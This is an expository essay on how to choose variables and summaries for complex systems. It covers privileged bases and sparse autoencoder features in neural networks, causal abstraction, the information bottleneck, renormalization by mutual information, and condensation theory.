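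### One computation, many sets of axes

Suppose that at some stage a network holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the next stage computes 3h₁ + h₂. We can rotate the axes by 45° and describe the same state by

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

The next stage then has to compute 2√2·a + √2·b, which is the same number. If we also adjust the weights that feed this stage, the network has different weights and activations but gives the same output on every input. A stage with a thousand numbers allows any rotation in a thousand dimensions.

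Most networks also contain steps that act on each neuron separately, and these steps break the symmetry. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the rotated axes the same state is (0, √2), which ReLU doesn't change because it has no negative entries. The only linear recodings that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the neurons, rescale each one by a positive factor, or do both. The architecture therefore singles out the neurons as axes wherever such a step acts, and researchers call these axes a privileged basis.

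Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. No step like ReLU acts on its coordinates, so in theory they should be arbitrary, but in trained models they aren't. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. They confidently rule out two other possible causes, rounding errors and the step that rescales activations between layers.

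Adam depends on the axes because it adjusts the step for each weight separately. On its first step, it moves every weight by the same amount, however steep the slope. If the slope is 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, Adam steps along the diagonal. If we describe the same slope in axes rotated by 45°, Adam takes equal steps along the new axes, which add up to a move along the first of the old ones. If this diagnosis is right, the special coordinates of the residual stream result from how engineers trained the model. We could rotate them away after training without changing the model's outputs.

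### Do learned features recur?

A privileged basis may not be useful. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for better directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. They then label each direction, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it.

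Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't split into smaller ones. They tested completeness on eight dictionaries for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one to see whether the smaller one would rebuild the activations more accurately. It usually did when the added features pointed in a new direction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Adding features close to existing ones usually made it less accurate, because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice.

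To test whether features can be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the dictionaries. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the pieces account for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something the pieces leave out.

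Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the compound features. Six features can describe pictures that combine three colours and three shapes, with two features active for each picture. A dictionary of nine features, such as "blue square" and "red circle", describes the same pictures with only one active at a time. Autoencoder training rewards having few active features, so a large dictionary tends to contain compounds even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The team recommends choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, and is unsure whether canonical units exist.

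The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed, which sets its starting weights, as well as on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

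With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older autoencoder design, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used that design and smaller dictionaries had reported more than 90% overlap. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

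A later study suggests that much of the disagreement is over the choice of axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features fired less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

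Taken together, though, the unstable features filled much the same region of activation space in every run, but along different axes each time. This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the space. The region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so the agreement between runs is less impressive than it would be for a smaller region. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling the features that recur, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence for the recurring features than for one true list, because all 96 runs shared a design, a dictionary size and a preference for sparsity.

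### Matching a network to an algorithm

Features describe only what a layer contains. Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm to describe what the network does with those contents. For example, a network might be given two pairs of objects and have to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes B₁, whether the first two objects match, then B₂, whether the last two match, and finally whether B₁ equals B₂.

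To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one input and save the part of its internal state that supposedly holds B₁. They then run it on a second input, but replace that part with the saved one. They make the same swap of B₁ in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. The score is the share of swaps for which they do.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on this task. No group of neurons in the trained network played the role of B₁ or B₂, but a match appeared when one layer was rotated. Researchers therefore usually allow some recoding before they look for the algorithm's variables, and what they find depends on how much they allow.

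Geiger and colleagues show the danger with a circuit that computes two quantities, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair matches. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair matches, so if we recode the circuit with D₁ as B₁ and that comparison as B₂, we get the natural algorithm. The same kind of comparison appeared as an unwanted natural latent when we regrouped three bits. Intervening on B₁ alone then becomes complicated, since we have to override D₁ and also change how D₂ depends on the objects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between a system and an algorithm carries over to any recoded version of the system, provided we translate the interventions too.

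Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how bad this can get. If the map between network and algorithm may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
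4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gets the task right.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's state determines the input, a complex enough map can compute from that state any variable the algorithm uses. If each output has some state that produces it, the map can send every swapped state to one that gives the required answer.

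Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that can't do the task. On the matching task, a nonlinear map passed more than 80% of swaps in a network with random, untrained weights, where guessing would pass about 50%. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this test, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then has Kristi give something to someone, and the model should supply "Juana". The algorithm's only internal variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size scored 100%. An untrained model has learned nothing about names, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

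The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. For a third algorithm on the matching task, which copies the first object and works out the rest at the end, even the nonlinear map stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether two bits differ. The network was small enough to list the possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that did the whole task alone, with an average of 536 consistent ways per subnetwork to read the neurons as logic gates. Starting instead from two different algorithms, they found a total of 159 perfect matches with the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

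Some of these explanations differ only by a redundant neuron, so the totals overstate the disagreement. More seriously, two different algorithms both got perfect scores. Larger networks had many more explanations, but training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

### What could justify restricting the map?

If unlimited maps make the test trivial, an obvious response is to allow only simple ones, usually linear. This makes the test somewhat informative again. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map scored almost perfectly only after full training, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map did so at every stage. A good linear match is therefore evidence that training has changed something.

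The usual justification is the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. Later layers take weighted sums of what they receive, so they can easily use information in that form. The hypothesis has exceptions. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols nonlinearly, though in 2025 they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

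Even linear maps can manufacture a match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. Let g be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Let n be a number that makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and suppose that n = −1 in both cases, since both subjects are singular. If we swap the woman's g into the man's sentence and hold n fixed, nothing happens. Now recode the state with the variables g and

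q = n − g.

The man's sentence has q = 0. If we replace its g with the woman's and hold q fixed, n becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the model outputs "the man are". Gender now seems to control the verb. Subtracting one variable from another has created a causal arrow here, although the same operation removed one in the shed example.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough. They then produce the gender effect in a real model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions.

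They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that models use an internal variable for carrying the one. With the slightly richer map, the researchers found two dimensions that behaved like this variable. Swapping in "no carry" could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted both dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

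The deletion test and the geometry both give researchers evidence beyond the score. For real subject-verb agreement, ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced the right verb. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the sentences was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, under any map at all, but they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do on untested inputs. For instance, if a model compares prices by a general method, the method should still work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

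This justifies the restriction better than a mere preference for straight lines does, but it doesn't pick out one class of maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system, the task and what people want explained. The new inputs must also differ in kind from the old ones, because the parasitic maps worked even on sentences held out of training. Once someone has chosen the range of inputs, whether a match holds across them is a fact about the network.

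### Distance and scale

The most obvious distance inside a network is depth, the number of layers between two points. All the activations at one depth form a Markov blanket between the input and everything later, so Wentworth's Telephone Theorem applies directly. But it may have nothing to summarise. If every layer identifies the input, as the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues assumes, then no information is lost along the way:

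I(input; layer 1) = I(input; layer 2) = … = H(input).

Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost surely preserves all the information in its input if its arithmetic is exact. To get a shorter summary, someone must choose how much precision counts or how much computation a later reader may use to extract the information. Depth is also partly a matter of convention, since an engineer can add a layer that copies its input without changing what the network computes.

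We could also count neurons as close when they interact strongly. The raw weights can't measure interaction strength, because a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 behaves exactly like one with weights of 20 and 0.3. We could instead change one neuron's activation by a typical amount and measure how much another neuron or the output changes. This deals with the rescaling, but it requires a set of inputs to average over and a way to compare changes. It also takes the individual neurons as the axes. We could search for the axes that interact least, but the result could depend on the inputs, much as the best division of the two pendulums depended on how far they swung.

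A third approach is to divide the weights, writing a layer's table of weights as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write to one direction. Such sums are not unique. For example, a layer that copies a point's two coordinates unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the horizontal part and a piece that copies the vertical part, but it is also the sum of two pieces that copy the parts along the diagonals. We can choose among them by requiring that only a few pieces matter on any one input. The choice then depends on which inputs we use and how small an effect we ignore.

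*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalization to neural networks. It states explicitly that the method needs a scale along which to summarise, a cutoff below which to discard detail, and a notion of which things are near each other. Each has several candidates. The scale could be depth, the length of the surrounding text, or the rank of patterns in the activations from strongest to weakest. "Near" could mean neighbouring words in the input, related items in the structure of language, or similar internal states.

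Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the cutoffs that an analyst imposes from those that a network acquires in training. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary is an imposed cutoff, and raising it can split a feature for scientists into separate ones for Einstein and Turing. A network acquires its own cutoff because its limited resources let it learn the structure of its data only down to some level of detail. Greenspan and colleagues want analysts to respect the network's cutoff when they choose their own. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but it requires measuring the network's cutoff, which requires a scale.

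They don't expect a single canonical scheme, and they suspect that the most natural scale, if there is one, combines several of the candidates. They hope that networks resemble systems in physics, where many different ways of averaging out detail lead to the same large-scale theory. If so, the choice of scale would matter much less than it seems to. One could test this by summarising the same network once by depth and once by the strength of its activation patterns, and checking whether the same quantities remain in both summaries.

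## Who chooses what a summary must predict?

Two observers can agree on a system's variables, parts and distances and still want to predict different things about it. For example, one may want to transcribe a recording of speech and need only the words, while the other wants to identify the speaker and needs the voice but few of the words.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use this example to introduce a general recipe for summaries. It starts with detailed data X and a second variable Y, the relevance variable, about which the summary must keep information. The best summary T of X is the one that minimises

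I(T; X) − β · I(T; Y).

The first term counts the bits of detail that T keeps about X, and I(T; Y) counts the bits it gives about Y. β is the weight on I(T; Y), so an extra bit of detail is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0 the best summary is a constant, and raising β allows more detail. Tishby and colleagues write that no single value of β is right.

In the information bottleneck solution, a state of X tends to join the summary class with the most similar probabilities for Y, so two states that give the same probabilities are treated identically. *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) gives an example in which X is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and Y is a noisy reading of X's absolute value. The best summary treats 2 and −2 alike, and also 1 and −1. If Y were a noisy reading of the sign, the best summary would treat 1 and 2 alike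 instead.

Statisticians call a summary T of X sufficient for Y if it keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). The number of heads in a series of coin flips is sufficient for the coin's bias, because the order of the flips adds nothing. The smallest sufficient summary merges all states that give the same predictions, and the bottleneck approaches it as β grows. In messy data, though, hardly any two states give exactly the same predictions, so a sufficient summary may be as long as the data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the bottleneck as a relaxation of sufficiency.

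Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, calculates how many bits a summary wastes on irrelevant detail. If Z is sufficient for Y, summarising Z instead of X gives exactly the same best trade-offs between compression and prediction. A summary T that also distinguishes between states with the same Z uses I(T; X | Z) extra bits that don't help predict Y, though they may be essential for predicting a different variable.

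The idea of merging states that give the same predictions is older than the bottleneck. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the bottleneck with two earlier constructions that also require a target. One groups a system's histories by what they imply about its future. The other, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, groups cases by the probability of the outcome that someone wants to explain.

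### Two bits and two targets

Let X consist of two independent fair bits, A and B. The table shows what four possible summaries keep.

| Summary | Bits of detail kept | Bits about A | Bits about whether A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether A and B differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If Y is A, the best summary for any β above 1 is A. If Y is whether the bits differ, the best summary is whether they differ. The two summaries share no information, even though both observers start from the same variables and probabilities. Someone who knows only A must still give even odds on whether the bits differ.

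Natural latents in effect make each part the target for the other, although their definition doesn't name a target. In the three-bit gas example, if X is the first chunk and Y the second, the best summary of X for predicting Y is the temperature bit. More generally, whenever an exact natural latent exists, it is the smallest sufficient summary of one part for predicting the other. This is because states of the first part with the same value of the latent give the same predictions about the second part, and states with different values give different predictions, since the second part reveals the latent.

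This suggests a reply to the two-bit example. Perhaps nobody has to choose Y, because the rest of the world can always serve as Y.

### The distant surroundings as the target

The best-developed version of this reply comes from physics. Renormalization repeatedly averages out short-range detail, and physicists have usually relied on intuition to choose the averaging rule. A bad rule gives a description with ever more interactions over ever longer distances. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) propose choosing the rule that keeps the most information about the system far from the block being summarised. Their method, real-space mutual information, has six steps.

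1. Generate many sample states of the system at equilibrium.
2. Choose a small block, put a buffer around it, and call what lies beyond the buffer the environment.
3. Choose how many summary variables the block gets and what values they can take.
4. Train one neural network to estimate the probabilities of the block's states, and another to estimate those of the block and environment together.
5. Use both estimates to adjust a third network, which turns the block into its summary, until the summary carries as much information about the environment as possible.
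6. Apply the finished rule to every block, which produces a smaller system, and start again.

The buffer is there because adjacent sites share much information that is irrelevant to large-scale behaviour. Without the buffer, the summary would use up its capacity on local detail.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tested the method on the two-dimensional Ising magnet, a square lattice of spins in which neighbours tend to align. They allowed one two-valued summary for each block of four spins. The trained rule gave all four spins equal weight, which reproduces the majority rule physicists have used since Leo Kadanoff's work in the 1960s.

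Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the method repeatedly to a lattice of 128 × 128 spins. Such a magnet has a critical temperature, below which most spins line up. With each round, magnets that started below this temperature looked colder and magnets that started above it looked hotter, which let them locate the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that describes how fast the range of correlations grows near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1.

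A harder test used dimers, which are like dominoes laid on a lattice so that each site belongs to exactly one. Over long distances the arrangement behaves like an electric field, although no single dimer resembles one. Physicists needed a clever mathematical mapping to see this. Given blocks of 8 × 8 sites and two summary variables, the method found combinations of the field's components without the mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that flipped together but were independent of the dimers and of other pairs, and the trained rule did not depend on them.

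Koch-Janusz and Ringel also trained a standard network on the noisy dimer data, but to reproduce the probabilities of the data. With only a few summary variables, this network tracked the pairs of spins, not the dimers. With more variables it also picked up dimer patterns, but mostly ones in which the field is zero. They consider this the correct result for recognising patterns, though useless for the physics. Since the data were the same, the difference in results came from the objective.

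### Why the textbook quantities come out

Physicists already had another meaning for "relevant". In renormalization, a quantity is relevant if its influence grows with each round of averaging, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks. This definition doesn't involve a Y, but Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) show in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* that the two meanings agree when Y is the distant environment.

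They consider a long cylinder made of rings of sites, with the block, the buffer and the environment side by side along it. Interactions are short-range, so anything that links the block to the environment must pass through every ring of the buffer. Each pattern of correlation weakens by its own fixed factor from one ring to the next. On a large cylinder of circumference L, with a buffer of length ℓ, the correlation that remains in pattern i is

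exp(−2πΔᵢℓ/L).

Here Δᵢ is the pattern's scaling dimension, a number that renormalization theory assigns to each quantity. The lower it is, the more relevant the quantity. For the two-dimensional Ising magnet at its critical temperature, the scaling dimension is 1/8 for the magnetisation (the excess of up spins over down spins) and 1 for the energy density, which depends on how often neighbouring spins align. If the buffer is as long as the circumference, the remaining correlations are 0.46 for the magnetisation and 0.002 for the energy density. A longer buffer increases the ratio between them.

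With a long enough buffer, then, only the most persistent pattern matters. Write ε for its remaining correlation, and r(v) and r(e) for its values in a block state v and an environment state e, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

P(v | e) ≈ P(v) · (1 + ε · r(v) · r(e)).

The environment changes the probabilities of the block's states only through r(v), so the best summary depends on the block only through r(v). The information r(v) carries about the environment is of order ε², and the bottleneck keeps nothing until β reaches about 1/ε² (4.8 in this example), after which the summary starts to track r(v).

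Gordon and colleagues checked this by solving the bottleneck equations numerically for a small Ising cylinder with a circumference of three sites. The threshold and the best summary both matched the prediction closely, and r(v) was the magnetisation along the edge of the block.

This result deserves considerable weight because magnetisation follows from the mathematics even though it isn't part of the target's definition. The derivation assumes short-range interactions, a long buffer and a single most relevant quantity, and many physical systems come close to meeting these conditions. But it also assumes the target. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand", and they use the environment as the target Y because they need the bottleneck to keep what renormalization keeps.

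### What the physicist still chooses

The method requires space to define a block or a buffer, and defining distance without space raises other problems. As with natural latents, relabelling states within the block or within the environment doesn't affect the result, but a recoding that mixes the two can.

The "distant" environment was also fairly close to the block in their experiments. To save computing time, they looked only at a window three times as wide as the block, so the environment was a border less than one block wide.

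The best rule depends on the block's size. For blocks of 2 × 2 Ising spins, it weights all the spins equally. For blocks of 6 × 6, it gives most weight to the spins on the boundary, because these interact directly with the surroundings. The ordinary magnetisation of a large block, which averages all its spins equally, is therefore not the best one-bit predictor of its surroundings.

The type of summary variable matters too. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the summaries keep all the information their blocks have about the environment, the interactions between summaries reach no further than those between blocks. Physicists want this from an averaging rule, but they usually fix the block size and the type of summary variable in advance, and then the summary often can't hold all the information.

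In a chain of spins grouped in twos, suppose the left spin of each block copies the surroundings on its left, the right spin copies those on its right, and the two are independent. The block then has 2 bits of information about its environment. A summary that copies the left spin keeps 1 bit. A majority rule that breaks ties at random keeps half a bit. A summary with three possible values instead of two could record the sum of the spins, which keeps 1.5 bits.

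Lenggenhager and colleagues found the same ranking of the two-valued rules in the one-dimensional Ising model, where copying one spin beats the majority rule. The ranking reverses in a simple model of a two-dimensional system, where all the spins in a block face the same connected surroundings. The researchers leave open whether the number and type of summary variables could come from the same principle.

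Greenspan and colleagues treat the number of summary variables as one of the method's two notions of scale. They say the method is well suited to spatially homogeneous systems. Later work, including *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023), has extended it to less regular ones.

Changing the target can alter the result much more than changing the block. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) studies variables with Gaussian statistics, for which the bottleneck has an exact solution. Suppose X is a row of readings and the target Y is a weighted sum of them plus independent noise. The best summary is then a noisy copy of the same weighted sum, whatever the weights are. If the weights vary slowly along the row, the summary describes a long wave. If they alternate between +1 and −1, it describes the shortest possible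 wave, which renormalization would normally discard first.

Kline and Palmer show that these bottleneck solutions correspond to a family of renormalization schemes that suppress detail gradually instead of cutting it off sharply. Choosing how the suppression works corresponds to choosing Y. With some choices of Y, the patterns that survive aren't waves, so "large scale" no longer means "long wavelength". Kline and Palmer suggest that in a living system Y could represent a biological function.

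Their theory even has a zoom factor that doesn't refer to space. A compression with parameter β has the factor

b = β/(β − 1),

and the factors multiply when one compression follows another. Two rounds at β = 2 have a factor of 2 each, and together they equal a single compression with a factor of 4. This works like halving the resolution of a picture twice, except that b measures how much the summary has lost relative to Y.

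### Is "everything distant" a neutral target?

Kline and Palmer remark that length or energy works perfectly well as a guide to what to discard in the vast majority of applications of renormalization, and that it seems odd to want more control. A defender of "natural" coarse-grainings can build on this. Gordon and colleagues similarly describe the appeal of using the environment as the target by saying that "the system itself defines relevance".

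There is a good argument for this view. If a summary is sufficient for the whole environment, it is also sufficient for anything that depends on the block only through the environment, such as the reading of an instrument in the environment. Observers interested in very different distant things could therefore share one summary. And if the buffer is long, one pattern accounts for nearly all the information that gets through it, so the shared summary can be short.

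But "nearly all the information" need not include what a particular observer can use. In an Ising magnet with no external field, reversing every spin gives an equally likely state. Suppose a distant observer's instruments detect whether neighbouring spins agree, but not which way they point. A one-bit summary of whether most of the block's spins are up or down gives zero bits about this observer's readings, because reversing every spin would reverse the summary but leave the readings unchanged. To predict those readings, a summary should track the energy density instead.

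The two-bit example therefore reappears in a standard physics model, with both targets far away. When the target is the whole environment, the magnetisation comes first because its correlation is much stronger (0.46 against 0.002 in the earlier example). That difference is an objective fact about the magnet, and it gives observers a good reason to agree if they can detect both quantities, but not if they can detect only one.

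Many useful targets are nearby, and a summary designed to predict the distant surroundings can discard them, just as the Telephone Theorem's infinite limit discards a gear's rotation speed.

### The system's own future

The system's own future is another candidate for a neutral target. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) applies the bottleneck with X as the present state and Y as the state a time Δt later. This removes the need for blocks and a buffer. It also works for systems such as the climate, where there is no clear gap between slow and fast variables.

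Schmitt and colleagues' main theorem is the counterpart in time of the cylinder result. If the present state contains everything relevant to the future, and the summary must be very short, the best summary tracks the pattern that fades most slowly. They also tried the method on real recordings, where these assumptions may fail. From microscope videos of cyanobacteria colonies, it extracted a variable that measures how synchronised the colony is. They also report interpretable variables for satellite videos of the atmosphere that they downloaded from YouTube.

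Someone still has to choose Δt, but this choice may matter less than it seems. If each pattern fades at its own constant rate, a longer Δt reduces the information that survives but doesn't change which pattern fades most slowly.

However, the slowest pattern may not be the one people need. In a combined model of the ocean and the atmosphere, deep-ocean temperature changes far more slowly than the weather. A very short summary would keep the ocean temperature and drop the front that will bring rain tomorrow. A longer summary could include both, but someone must decide how long to make it.

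The future of a system also depends on what counts as part of it. Suppose the satellite videos came from two broadcasters, each with its own logo in the corner. The logo never changes during a video, so it would be the most predictable feature of the pixels, and a one-bit summary would record which broadcaster made the video instead of anything about the weather. A meteorologist would crop out the logos before starting, because the forecast is meant to be about the atmosphere.

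## Can one set of summaries serve every question?

Perhaps nobody has to choose a target if some summaries help with many targets. The pressure in a room helps predict whether the windows will break, whether a balloon will shrink and whether a person can breathe, so people with different concerns could all use it. The hope is that summaries that are good for many questions don't depend on anyone's particular purposes.

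Soto (2024), in *Why does generalization work?*, argues that this kind of reasoning is circular. Pressure is one way of sorting microstates into classes. It seems important because it tells us about other ways of sorting them that we already care about, such as whether a person in the room survives. Nobody could learn that pressure matters by looking at the microstates alone. Soto also thinks, on combinatorial grounds, that pressure doesn't help with more questions than other summaries do, because for any other summary one can construct just as many questions that it helps to answer.

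### Counting questions

For example, two fair bits, A and B, give four equally likely microstates. A yes-or-no question is defined by the set of microstates for which the answer is yes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 questions, including two trivial ones that always have the same answer. Someone who knows only A can answer four with certainty: the two trivial ones, whether A is 1, and whether A is 0. Someone who knows only whether A and B differ can also answer exactly four. In general, a summary that sorts the microstates into k classes is enough to answer exactly 2ᵏ questions, whatever the classes are.

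The tie remains even when we count questions that a summary only partly answers. If two summaries have classes of the same sizes, some shuffling of the microstates turns the first summary into the second. The same shuffling turns each question into another question, so if the first summary gives 0.3 bits about a question, the second gives 0.3 bits about the shuffled question. For every question that pressure helps with, a shuffled version of pressure therefore helps equally with a shuffled question. The same holds for questions about the future, because in deterministic physics the present microstate fixes the future one.

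The argument assumes equally likely microstates, as physicists usually do for an isolated gas of known energy, and it compares only summaries with matching class sizes. A summary that splits the four states evenly gives a total of 4.5 bits about the 16 questions, while one that separates a single state from the other three gives 4.2. Counting can therefore be a reason to prefer some class sizes, but not to prefer a sensible summary over a scrambled one with the same class sizes.

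Satosi Watanabe proved a related result about pairs of things, the ugly duckling theorem. If predicates true of the same birds count as one, there are again 16 predicates for three ducklings and a cygnet. Four are true of both the first and second ducklings: one true of only those two, one true of those two and the third duckling, one true of those two and the cygnet, and one true of all four birds. The first duckling and the cygnet also share exactly four. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, so if resemblance is measured by the number of shared properties, a duckling resembles a cygnet as much as it resembles another duckling.

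The four things could also be microstates of a gas. Two microstates with the same temperature share no more properties than two with different temperatures, so counting shared properties gives no reason to group microstates into macrostates by temperature. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue" as cases of one general theorem.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson points out that the problem arises even with finitely many properties, although philosophers often present it as one about infinitely many. Blumson argues that the solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are.

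If the weights depend only on how many birds a predicate is true of, every pair still ties, so the weights have to favour some predicates over others that are true of equally many birds. If we count "is a duckling" twice, any two ducklings share five points, while a duckling and the cygnet share four. If we instead count "is the first duckling or the cygnet" twice, those two become the most similar pair. Giving simple predicates more weight would also break the tie, but which predicates are simple depends on the language we write them in.

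### The information desk

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, starts from a list of questions and, in effect, gives no weight to any others. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The set of notebooks is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch.

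A single compressed file would work badly, because the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer any question. A separate notebook for each question would also be wasteful. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a guest who asked about both would get that material twice. It's better to put differential equations in their own notebook and tag it with both subjects.

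In the mathematical version, the *given variables* X₁, X₂ and so on are the answers to the questions on the list, and the latents are the contents of the notebooks. Λ_S is the latent that contributes to the set S of given variables. Together, the latents that contribute to a given variable must determine it.

The *conditioned score* of a set of questions Q is the expected amount of text that a clerk fetches to answer it:

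score(Q) = the sum of H(Λ_S | all latents with the tags in S and more), over every S that overlaps Q.

The score is conditional because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the fluid mechanics notebook can build on the other. The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_Q) for every set of questions, the store is a *perfect condensation*.

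In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools. If the topic is animals, each word is independently "cat" or "dog"; if it is tools, each is "hammer" or "saw". The three words share one bit of topic, much as the chunks of gas in the earlier example share a temperature, and each word adds one bit of detail. The table shows how many bits a clerk fetches from each of three stores.

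| Question | Bits in the answer | Each word stored separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The store that tags the topic with all three words is a perfect condensation. The last store has to keep a second copy of the topic with word 1, and a guest has to read both copies whenever a question involves word 1 and another word.

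### A coin of unknown bias

Demski's example of a latent that contributes to everything is a coin's bias, where the given variables are the coin's flips. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads. The bias takes 1 bit to record, and each flip then takes another 0.47 bits.

| Flips asked about | Bits in the answer | Each flip stored separately | Bias stored in a shared notebook |
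|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 10.00 | 5.69 |

The shared notebook is much more wasteful for one flip than for ten. The excess equals the uncertainty about the bias that remains after someone has seen the flips in question, which is 0.47 bits after one flip and 0.003 bits after ten. If each given variable is a batch of ten flips instead of a single flip, the same notebook is within 0.003 bits of perfect for every query.

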